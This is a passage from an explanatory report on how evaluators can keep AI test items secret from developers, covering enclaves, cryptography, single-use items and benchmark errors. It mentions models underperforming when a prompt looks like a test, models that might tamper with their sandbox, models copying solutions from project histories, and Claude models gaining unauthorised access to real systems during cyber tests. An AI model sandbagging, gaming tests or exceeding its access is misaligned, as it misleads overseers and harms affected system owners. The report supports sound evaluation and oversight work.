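| Weights | Google's statement of which model it was | That customers get the same model |

The method is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. This is a reasonable assumption if the cloud company has no stake in the test. In the pilot, the developer owned the cloud company, which also verified the attestation. The 2024 trial was more independent because Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services, and neither owned the model or the questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues add that anyone could run such a service. AVERI would have had a stronger guarantee if the enclave had run in another company's cloud and someone other than Google had checked the attestation report.

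Still, Google would have found it harder to read AVERI's prompts than to break a promise of zero data retention. A developer can break such a promise just by leaving a log switched on. In the pilot, Google would have had to put a leak into the unchecked code, alter the operating system or issue a false attestation, and each would have required deliberate work by people who could later be found out. An accidental leak was unlikely except through the unchecked code. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Google couldn't read the prompts without tampering with its own system or leaking them through code AVERI hadn't checked, which is weaker than the claim in the announcement.

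An enclave also doesn't stop a developer from submitting a special version of the model, because attestation covers only the software, and the weights are data that the developer uploads. The enclave could compute a hash of the weights, which would show whether two tests used the same model, but the evaluator would need similar evidence from the computers that serve the public to confirm that they run that model too. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped models as a possible future addition to OpenMined's software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security devices for AI hardware that could prove that an evaluation ran on the relevant model and that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training.

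### Attacks on the hardware

Even correct software can't protect the items if someone breaks the chip's own defences. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention three kinds of attack that researchers have found against earlier enclaves:

- **Microarchitectural data sampling** recovers scraps of another program's data from the processor's internal buffers.
- **Fault injection** disturbs the chip, for instance by changing its voltage, so that it makes an error that reveals a secret or skips a check.
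- **Side-channel attacks** infer secrets from things like timing, power use or patterns of memory access.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues argue that these discoveries helped processor enclaves mature and earn more trust. GPU enclaves have had less time to mature and were still in public testing in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that their resistance to deliberate attack is unclear and that secure evaluation might need new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes existing implementations as "likely limited", although NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions.

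How much this matters depends on who runs the data centre. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, which the operator always has but an outside hacker rarely does. If the developer hosts the enclave, the company with the strongest motive to read the items is also in the best position to attack the chip. Such an attack may be unlikely for a safety benchmark, because the developer would risk a scandal to see a few hundred prompts. A government institute whose items contain classified knowledge about weapons would have more reason to insist on a neutral host.

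### Models too large for one chip

The pilot's model fitted on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models are too big for one. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 H100s, just to store the weights. At two bytes per weight it would need 25, with no room left for the intermediate values the model computes while it answers.

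Each of those chips has to be part of the protected system, so the evaluator needs an attestation from each one, and the chips have to encrypt everything they send one another. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted that the H100 supported protected computing on a single chip, suggested that extending this to several chips might not be too difficult, and estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away. Trask and colleagues still describe large clusters as their next milestone, so the pilot doesn't show that the method works for the biggest models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test.

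Encryption hides the content of messages between chips but not their timing. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing could leak proprietary information about the model. It might also reveal something about the test. An operator who can watch the traffic could estimate the length of each answer. If the model uses different groups of weights for different kinds of text, the operator might also be able to infer something about a question's subject from the traffic pattern.

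### Agents that need tools

An enclave protects the test items by controlling what leaves it, but an agent has to act on things outside the model. Suppose one of the 500 items asks the model to break into a simulated network. The evaluator could put the whole network inside the enclave, but the developer would then have to approve the software that runs it. The evaluator could hardly redact that software, because working servers need far more than an allowlist of arithmetic functions permits. The developer would therefore either see how the task works or have to accept code it can't check.

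The evaluator could instead keep the network on its own machines. The model would send each command from the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator's harness would run the command and return the result. AVERI's prompts and answers already travelled this way, so the developer would see only how much data passed and when. But a program that exchanges thousands of messages with the evaluator is harder for the developer to supervise than one that releases a single table of scores. The developer would probably want to limit the traffic to protect its weights.

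Secrecy is harder to keep when the model has internet access, because an enclave doesn't stop test items from leaking through search queries. If the developer is Google, the evaluator would have to avoid Google's search engine. Letting the enclave contact websites directly would be worse, because any unchecked code inside could then send the items out. The evaluator can reduce the risk by running searches from its own computers, or avoid it by giving the model a stored copy of selected web pages.

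Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test advanced models on tasks such as hacking. They write that if a model tried to change its harness, its weights or the sandbox that confines it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop at once. Their own account of attestation casts doubt on this, because the enclave measures each layer as it loads, and their example of the administrator who logs in afterwards shows that software can change after the attestation report is produced. To stop a model mid-test, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself as it ran.

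### Looking at the model's internals

So far, the evaluator has only sent prompts and read answers. Hiding the items stops a developer from training a model to underperform on those exact questions, a danger that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions. But the developer could still suppress the model's hacking ability whenever a prompt looks like a test. If the model does badly on all 500 items, the evaluator may want to examine the model's internal values for signs that it can do more than it shows.

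Developers rarely allow this, and Brundage and colleagues say access to source code, training data and internal test results is just as limited. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's premises. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), which covers techniques such as interpretability research and fine-tuning tests, calls on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

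*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators study a model's internals inside an enclave. This is meant to catch problems that prompts alone can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove properly. The enclave protects the weights and the test. A standard interface gives the evaluator's code access to useful signals from inside the model without exposing the weights, and a controlled exit limits how much information can leave.

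The controlled exit matters because raw internal values can give away the weights. Suppose that one step in a model multiplies a list of *n* numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce *y* = *Wx*. An evaluator who sees *x* and *y* for *n* independent inputs can collect them in two tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate:

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

If *n* is 4,096, the evaluator needs 4,096 pairs to copy that part of the model. The model computes one pair for every token it reads, so 500 items of 300 tokens each would produce 150,000 pairs.

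To prevent this, the evaluator could do its analysis inside the enclave and take out only the conclusion. For example, it could train a small classifier on the internal values to detect whether the model treats a prompt as a test, then export only the classifier's accuracy and the number of items it flagged. But researchers who study a model's internals often need to see one result before they can decide what to measure next. Each new question could require another approval, and each answer would count toward the developer's limit on how much information can leave the enclave.

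The proposal includes three arrangements for who hosts and controls the system, so that developers with different concerns might agree to take part. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the 2025 assessments of attacks and multi-chip systems don't support that much confidence. The interface for examining a model's internals has been designed but not built. The proposal recommends a small pilot facility to build it and test whether it gives evaluators enough to work with while keeping the weights secret.

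## What other ways are there to hide a test or survive a leak?

An evaluator that can't use a secure enclave can run the test on a computer outside the developer's control, or encrypt the items so that the developer's computers can process them without decrypting them. It can also assume that some items will leak and design the test so that a leak does less damage.

### Running the test somewhere else

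With an open-weight model, the evaluator can run the 500 items on its own machines, so the developer doesn't learn the date of the test and can't substitute a special version of the model. Rajore and colleagues point out that everyone else then has to trust the evaluator to run the test correctly. If the evaluator formats the prompts badly and the model scores too low, the developer can't check the prompts for the mistake.

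A company can also hand a closed system to the tester. In the Face Recognition Vendor Test, NIST runs companies' face recognition software on "sequestered" images, which the companies never see. Truong and colleagues report that in the 2006 round NIST tested every vendor on the same data in the same environment. NIST often keeps the images secret after a round ends so that companies can't tune later products to them. It publishes its protocols and detailed results but reveals little about the specific tasks. Governments and the biometrics industry rely on the scores largely because they regard NIST as neutral.

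Medical AI has a similar arrangement. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that sends models to the institutions that hold patient data, so the data never leave.

Developers of frontier models have more to lose by handing over their systems. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for that training and could try to remove its safeguards, so governments and developers also treat weight security as a matter of national security. The files would also expose the model's architecture. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival could save a lot of computing by learning the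 design.

A developer also has more to lose from a leak than an evaluator does, because the evaluator can write another test, at some expense, but the developer can't recall leaked weights. Face recognition companies have a reason to accept NIST's terms, because government customers use the results. No comparable customer or law yet makes frontier developers hand over their weights to protect a test.

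A trusted intermediary could receive the developer's weights and the evaluator's 500 items, run the test, report the score and delete everything. Bucknall and colleagues consider this politically difficult, because the developer would have to give up some control. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) say in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that such third parties are rarely practical, because they need strong security and expertise that few have, and there is often no candidate that both sides trust.

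An intermediary would also be an attractive target, since one break-in could expose both the weights and the test. Neither the developer nor the evaluator could easily confirm that the intermediary had deleted its copies, a weakness shared with zero data retention. Moving a very large model off the developer's specialised systems would take considerable engineering. The intermediary could avoid the move by supervising the test in the developer's data centre, but that would put the test items back on the developer's machines.

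### Calculating with secrets

Secure multi-party computation lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. One common method splits every secret number into random-looking shares.

Suppose the evaluator's secret is 12, and both sides keep only the last two digits of every sum. The evaluator picks 57 at random, keeps it, and sends the developer 55, because 57 + 55 = 112, which ends in 12. The developer can't infer anything from 55 alone, since the secret could still be any number from 0 to 99. The developer splits its own secret, 30, into 81 for the evaluator and 49 for itself. The evaluator adds 57 and 81 to get 138, and keeps 38. The developer adds 55 and 49 to get 104, and keeps 04. Adding 38 and 04 gives 42, the sum of the two secrets.

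Addition is fast because each party works alone. The parties have to exchange messages to multiply two secrets, and some of the other functions in a language model take several rounds of messages each.

Rajore and colleagues built this method into TRUCE, their system for private benchmarking, and compared it with ordinary processing and with a secure enclave. They used public models and datasets on NVIDIA H100 chips:

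| Model | Samples | Ordinary processing, per sample | Enclave, per sample | Multi-party computation, per sample | Data exchanged in multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, a small text model | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata, a Hindi model | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 75.7 TB |
| Llama2-7B, with 7 billion parameters | 5,153 | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 199 TB |

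For Llama2-7B, multi-party computation took about 230 times as long as ordinary processing, while the enclave added about 1 per cent to the processing time. With multi-party computation, the two machines exchanged about 39 gigabytes per sample over a link of 24 gigabits per second. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, the transfer alone would take about five minutes per sample.

In the test for Llama2-7B, the model only has to give the last word of a passage. A model that writes a longer answer has to repeat the calculation for every token. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, project that SIGMA, the cryptographic system that TRUCE uses, would take about 115 seconds per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. A 200-token answer would then take more than six hours, and 500 such answers,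 one after another, about 133 days. These times don't include the roughly 1.4 terabytes of keys that SIGMA needs before it starts.

Models run under full cryptographic protection have stopped getting larger. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest such model grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, but the conventional models tested in 2025 and 2026 had only 7 or 8 billion. One system handled a 70-billion-parameter model, but it encrypted only part of the computation.

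Homomorphic encryption would suit the usual arrangement better, because the developer could keep its weights on its own computers. The evaluator encrypts an item, the developer's computers process it without decrypting it, and only the evaluator can decrypt the answer. Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 7.6 minutes per token when the system handles 32 questions together, and about four hours per token when it handles one question alone. *ENSI* (2025) reports more than twice the speed of NEXUS, the system behind that projection, but on a model with only 700 million parameters.

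Besides being slow, many of these systems replace some of the model's functions with simpler approximations, so the evaluator would have to show that the encrypted version answers like the original. Most also assume that both sides follow the protocol honestly, and protecting against a party that cheats adds far more overhead. SIGMA needs a "dealer" to prepare the keys, so the evaluator has to trust that the dealer won't help the developer. TRUCE's version requires both sides to know the model's architecture. Even perfect encryption may reveal the number and length of the test items.

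### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing some of the numbers in it. An AI developer could use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced an answer, while keeping the weights secret.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to entire tests. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, runs the model on each item, and attaches a proof that a model with that hash gave the answer. Customers can later challenge the developer to prove that an answer from its public service came from the same weights. This addresses the risk that a developer gives evaluators one version of the model and customers another, which keeping the test secret can't prevent.

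A zero-knowledge proof protects the developer's secrets from the evaluator, but it doesn't hide the test from the developer. In South and colleagues' scheme, the test inputs are public. In ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, the auditor sends its audit to the developer, which runs it on the hidden weights and training data and proves the result. Bucknall and colleagues object that both schemes let the developer see the whole audit. The developer needs the test items because it has to do the calculation.

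An evaluator could still combine a proof with an enclave. The enclave would run the secret test and publish a hash of the model's weights. After release, the evaluator would send the public service an ordinary question and ask for proof that weights with the same hash had answered it. This would link the secret test to the product on sale without exposing any test items.

The main obstacle to such proofs has been the time they take, and this has fallen quickly:

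- **zkLLM**, a system from 2024, needs about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.
- **Sable** takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, according to *Sable* (2026). At that rate, 2,048 tokens would take about 30 to 50 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. The same paper cites another system, FlashProve, that reaches a similar speed and does hide them.
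- **Attestable**, a commercial product, can prove 53 tokens per second on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. That figure comes from the vendor's blog, and Xia and colleagues note that nobody has peer-reviewed it.

Other methods save time by checking only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried sampled proofs on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in one run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks the values along selected paths through the network. The developer commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. But the proof includes the weights along those paths, so repeated checks would gradually reveal the model.

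### Hashing the answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions but only hashes of its answers. Anyone can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches, much as a website checks a password without storing it. Bricman wanted to let developers measure dangerous knowledge without giving everyone a set of correct answers about weapons.

Experts write the questions and hash their own answers. They then try to answer one another's questions, and an auditor keeps only the questions for which enough of the hashed answers match. The auditor can therefore check the quality of the test without learning the answers.

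The weakness is that an attacker can hash guesses too. Bricman suggests slowing this down with a hash function that takes about a minute on one processor core. He also adds the question to each answer before hashing it, so an attacker has to start again for every question. Neither measure helps much when there are few possible answers. If each of the 500 items had four options, an attacker could try them all on one core in 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Trying 10,000 chemical names for one question would take about a week on one core, but ten minutes on 1,000 cores. A language model could shorten the search further by listing the most likely answers first.

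A hash also changes completely if the answer differs by one character, so the method needs questions whose answers have exactly one correct wording. Hashing can't grade a program that exploits a security flaw, because many different programs would work.

Hashing adds little to a test that the evaluator grades on its own machines, since the answer key never leaves them. It helps when the developer runs the test itself, but the developer then sees every question and can lie about the score. Bricman suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might one day prevent such lies. He also warns that the questions could draw attention to dangerous subjects. Evaluators could mix in harmless questions as decoys, but if only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90 per cent and get every important question wrong.

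### Using each item once

An evaluator that has to expose its questions can avoid reusing them. Suppose it divides the 500 questions at random into five batches of 100 and uses one batch in each round. If the developer stores the first batch and trains on it, the next round still uses questions the developer's computers have never received.

Smaller batches make each score less precise. For a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error rises from 2.2 points on the full test to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 points on a batch of 100.

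The difference between two models tested on separate batches has a standard error of about 7.1 points, so it has to reach almost 14 points to be statistically significant. Repeating each question doesn't help much. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of success on half the questions and a 10 per cent chance on the rest, asking each question ten times reduces the standard error of its score only from 5 points to about 4.1, because most of the remaining error comes from which questions happened to be in the batch.

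The evaluator can make the items last longer by testing several developers' models with the same batch on the same day. Five batches then cover five rounds, however many models take part. But a developer that submits one candidate after another either uses up a batch each time or sees the same items again.

Alternatively, the evaluator could use 400 items repeatedly and keep 100 in reserve to check for leaks. Suppose that a quarter of the 400 leak and that a model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent now answers 95 per cent of the leaked items correctly. Its score on the 400 rises by about 14 points, while its score on the reserve stays at about 40 per cent. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 5.5 points, so the evaluator would detect a leak of this size about 70 per cent of the time. It could run this check only once, because doing so exposes the reserve.

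Revealing used batches can also help outsiders trust the test. Before the first round, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic commitment to each item, which fixes the item's content without revealing it. After each round, it could reveal that round's items and prove that it hadn't altered them after seeing the scores. Rajore and colleagues propose similar commitments for auditing the quality of private tests. If fewer than 95 per cent of a test's items were good, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have less than a 0.6 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

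Single-use batches still reveal the test's style and subject. After the first round, the developer has 100 examples of what the other 400 items look like. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, training on prompts from the same source as a test roughly doubled a model's score without using any of the test's own items.

### Generating new items

A computer program can produce far more questions than human experts can write. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks in which a program fills templates with random details and works out the correct answers, so each model gets new questions. For the security test, a template might produce a small server program with a missing length check in a randomly chosen function. The evaluator would know where the flaw was because its software had put it there.

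This protects well against memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in leaked mathematics problems, contaminated models lost their advantage. But a developer that collects enough examples can infer the template, write a similar program and train on thousands of generated questions. The model might then become very good at finding missing length checks of that type without improving at security in general.

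Random details also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose 500 items come from ten templates, and the model solves either all or none of the items from a given template. The test then has only ten independent results, and at 50 per cent accuracy its standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. The error should be smaller in real tests, but an evaluator still needs many templates as well as many items, and each new template takes expert work. Templates suit subjects in which software can calculate the right answer, but many safety questions depend on human judgment.

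### Replacing and marking items

An evaluator can replace the whole test on a schedule, as ARC Prize does, but a leak can affect every model released before the next replacement. Anthropic alone released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. Replacing the test also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a newer model may score higher only because the new questions are easier. The evaluator can keep some old questions to link the old and new tests, but those are the ones most likely to have leaked.

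An evaluator can add a long random code to every file or item in its test to help find out whether a developer has trained on it. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, includes such a code in its files. An honest developer can search its training data for the code and remove any files that contain it. If a later model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a copy, because the chance of guessing even ten random digits is one in ten billion.

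A dishonest developer can delete the code and keep the questions. A visible code also lets the developer, and perhaps the model, recognize the prompt as a test. A less obvious mark would be a choice between equally good wordings. The evaluator could write 1,000 versions of an item that differ only in invented names, pick one at random, and send only that one. A later model that had not seen the item would have only a one in 1,000 chance of giving the chosen version the highest probability. Sending each developer a different version would also let the evaluator find out which company had leaked the item.

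Checking probabilities may detect leaks that are too small to raise a score, like the single copy in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. But the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, which the developer may refuse to give. The evaluator also has to submit the chosen versions again to check them, and by the time it finds a leak, the test has lost its value.

### How the methods compare

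For a closed frontier model, the evaluator's most practical choice is to combine single-use items with an enclave, or with zero data retention if it can't get an enclave. The enclave reduces the chance of a leak, and single-use items limit the damage if one happens. Cryptography would require less trust in hardware, but it is still too slow to hide a test of this size on a large model.

| Method | What it hides from the developer | Whom the evaluator or public must trust | Main cost | Use on frontier models |
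|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running open weights | The whole test | The evaluator | Computers large enough for the model | Open-weight models only |
| Handing the system to the tester | The whole test | The tester | The developer risks losing its weights | No known case with a frontier developer's weights |
| Trusted intermediary | The whole test | The intermediary | A secure, neutral organisation with expert staff | No known case |
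| Secure enclave | Items and, if needed, scoring code | The chip manufacturer and usually the cloud company | Legal work and code review | Pilot on one of Google's smaller commercial models |
| Multi-party computation | Items, but perhaps not their length or number | Both parties to follow the protocol, and sometimes a dealer | About 230 times the processing time in TRUCE's 7-billion-parameter test | None; 13 billion parameters is the largest conventional model with full protection |
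| Homomorphic encryption | Items, but perhaps not their length or number | The developer to run the agreed model | Minutes to hours per token at 70 billion parameters, by projection | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing | The cryptography | Seconds to minutes per pass in recent systems | Trials on open-weight models |
| Hashed answers | Answer keys only | The developer to report its score honestly | Only questions with one exact answer | No reported case |
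| Single-use items | Items for later rounds | The developer during each round | Standard error rises from 2.2 to 5 points | Yes; the enclave pilot drew on unused reserve prompts |
| Generated items | Future items, until the developer infers the template | The developer not to train on the template | Expert work on many templates | Suited to commercial models, and some benchmarks generate items |
| Scheduled replacement | Items in the next version | The developer until the next replacement | A new test each time, and weaker comparisons | Yes, by ARC Prize |
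| Marked strings | Nothing | The developer to leave the marks in place | Extra checks on every later model | Yes, in public benchmarks |

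## What does secrecy cost?

An evaluator that hides its 500 items from the developer usually hides them from everyone else too, including people who might have found mistakes in them.

### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a test of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. More than 60 mathematicians helped to create it, and other experts reviewed each problem. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 of those problems needed correcting (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*).

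The true figure was far higher. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

Sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the low 2024 estimate. If 42 per cent of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty one about once in 3,500 tries. The test grew after 2024, and the newer problems may have been faulty more often, but the second reviewers probably also missed many errors.

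At least one published conclusion depended on the low estimate of errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated that existing models, given unlimited attempts, would solve at most 70 per cent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which exclude the hardest tier. Of the remaining 30 per cent, it allowed 10 per cent for errors and concluded that the other 20 per cent were probably too hard for the models. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 43 per cent of the problems in those tiers (128 of 300), so errors alone could account for all the problems that seemed out of reach.

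Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the models scored higher on the new version but ranked in a similar order. The faulty test had therefore ranked the models fairly well but understated their abilities. That is a serious weakness in a safety test, because an evaluator that marks correct answers as wrong may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

### A public test with similar problems

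SWE-bench Pro, a programming test released by Scale AI, has a public set of 731 tasks. In each task, a model has to change a real software project, and automated tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older test. In July OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing the public tasks.

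OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the audit worked. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4 per cent of the whole set). Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the whole set is broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete work passed.

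The scores themselves were a clue that some tasks were broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the sound ones could account for at most 70 points of that top score, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks.

The two cases show that experienced test makers can publish scores for months from a test with faults in about 30 per cent of its items, or more. Outsiders can look for such faults when the tasks are public. OpenAI didn't need Scale AI's permission to audit the public tasks, and anyone who doubts the result can examine the same tasks. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to much of it, but other outsiders had only a few sample problems and Epoch AI's assurances.

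These cases can't show that private tests contain more errors than public ones, because the subjects differ and a mistake in a mathematical problem isn't the same as a badly written software test. OpenAI's count also leaves out any faults that its first filter missed. The cases don't show that secrecy delayed the discovery of errors either, because both audits relied on AI models that had only recently become good enough to help.

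Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that its errors get fixed, either. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a public test in which models turn questions into database queries. The check found errors in 68 tasks. BIRD's maintainers had changed 21 of those in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 as they were. Publishing SWE-bench Pro also had a drawback. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

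A private evaluator can get some of the benefit of openness by letting independent experts examine its items under a confidentiality agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators who meet a standard, so that the public wouldn't have to see the tests. Epoch AI's experience suggests that reviewers should work out the answers themselves, because a light review isn't enough. AI models can help them do this, preferably open-weight models run on the evaluator's own computers, so that no developer receives the items.

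### When the test maker sells training data

Some companies that make private tests also sell training data to the developers whose models they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) argues that this is a risk, because a company that earns money from developers has a reason to keep them happy, and outsiders who can't see the questions can't tell whether this affects the rankings.

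The other risk remains even if everyone is honest. The experts who write a company's training data have their own ideas of a good answer, so if they also grade the test answers, they may prefer models that learned from their work. The training tasks may also resemble the test questions, even if no question appears in both.

Bansal and Maini simulated the effect of the experts' preferences with two imaginary companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models' replies to about 800 other prompts. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7 per cent of the time, whereas Claude preferred that same model only 39.1 per cent of the time. Changing the judge therefore moved the result by almost 12 points without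 any deliberate favouritism.

The effect may be smaller in a real company, because a staff of experts has more varied tastes than a single AI model. The simulation also doesn't measure the financial risk. Truong and colleagues apply the argument to Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs the SEAL leaderboards, but they don't present evidence that SEAL has favoured a customer.

Publishing a test would let other people mark the answers again, though it wouldn't remove a conflict of interest. An evaluator with a private test can allow similar checks by releasing retired questions with the models' answers and its own marks. It can also name its customers and use different staff for training data and testing. The judges' taste matters less if a program can check the answers, as in FrontierMath, but the choice of questions can still favour a customer.

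### What the developer knows about its own model

Developers know how to get the best out of their models, and an evaluator that tells them nothing may lose that help. In 2023 Anthropic described an audit of one of its models by ARC, now known as METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's method.

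This matters most in a test of dangerous abilities, because an evaluator that uses a model badly will underestimate the danger. Even one setting can change the score. In Epoch AI's tests on FrontierMath, GPT-5 scored 25 per cent with the usual limit of 100,000 tokens and 29 per cent with ten times that limit, though part of the difference may be chance.

Bucknall and colleagues accept that the developer often knows best how to test its model, but argue that it could pass on much of this knowledge without seeing the test, by giving the evaluator better access and more information. They think the evaluator's independence may be worth the time it might waste rediscovering what the developer already knows. In the GPT-5 example, the developer could have spotted the problem from the token limit alone. Epoch AI now publishes its full prompt, its limits and a dozen sample problems, so a developer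 can practise with the harness and suggest better settings.

A developer can also let the evaluator use its best system directly. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports on a Google system of AI agents that Epoch AI tested on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers didn't look at the problems or at the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. This was before the correction, so errors in the test may explain some of the failures. Epoch AI still had to trust the developers not to look, but it could keep the test secret and still use the developer's best tools.

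How much an evaluator loses by keeping its test secret also depends on its job. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says an outside assessor may confirm the developer's own results, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. To confirm a result, the assessor needs the developer's exact prompts and scoring rubrics, so there is no test to hide from the developer. An expert who designs a test for the company's internal use can't hide it either. Secrecy is mainly useful when the assessor tests the model with different methods, and the Forum says that a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough access for that work.

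### Reporting a fault so that the developer can fix it

A developer that learns only that its model failed 12 per cent of a secret safety test can do little to fix the faults. To reproduce a fault, its engineers need the prompt, the settings, the model version and the complete answer. They may also need to discuss what they find with the evaluator. Anthropic credits the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, with materially improving the security of its systems, and says such partnerships work best when the technical teams cooperate closely.

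The evaluator can keep its items secret during the test and disclose some afterwards. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 60 of the 500 items. The evaluator could send the developer 10 of these with full transcripts, leave those 10 out of later scoring, and keep the other 50 secret. If the next version refuses all 10 but still helps with 40 of the 50, the developer has blocked the disclosed examples but left the general behaviour mostly unchanged.

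A model's answers vary, so it will probably pass a few of the 50 items on a second attempt even if the developer has changed nothing. The evaluator can reduce this effect by running each item ten times, and can also add new items of the same kind.

Disclosure uses up part of the test, but only 2 per cent of the items in this example. The evaluator would lose more if every failure had a different cause, because the developer might then need to see all 60. The evaluator also can't always choose when to disclose. If it finds a way around a public model's safeguards that attackers could use immediately, it should report the details at once, even if that ruins the items.

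### Tests that can do harm

A developer may want to watch a test because the test itself could hurt someone. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and that a mistake in the setup of an outside evaluator's test environment gave them internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, during a test in which it had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

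Reuters reported that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed them by 31 August. The company also planned new rules for third-party testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic attributes the July incidents to the faulty setup and the models' own behaviour, so they don't show that secrecy causes accidents. But someone still has to monitor the tests, because the affected organisations may not notice a problem. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time of its disclosure, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular, an outside evaluator. Such a review needs detailed records, which the evaluator must keep itself if the developer has promised zero data retention or the model runs in an enclave.

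Developers also have reason to ask how well an evaluator protects what they share with it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they accessed no sensitive information. A similar theft could do more harm if the evaluator had access to an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

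The danger comes from what the model does, and the developer and the evaluator can often control that without the developer reading the test. If a test consists only of written questions and the model has no tools, monitoring would prevent very little. If the model can attack computers on a simulated network, the developer could use a dummy task to inspect the barrier around that network beforehand. During the test, a monitor could stop the model whenever it tried to contact an address outside an agreed list. The list would reveal something about the size of the network, but not how to break into it.

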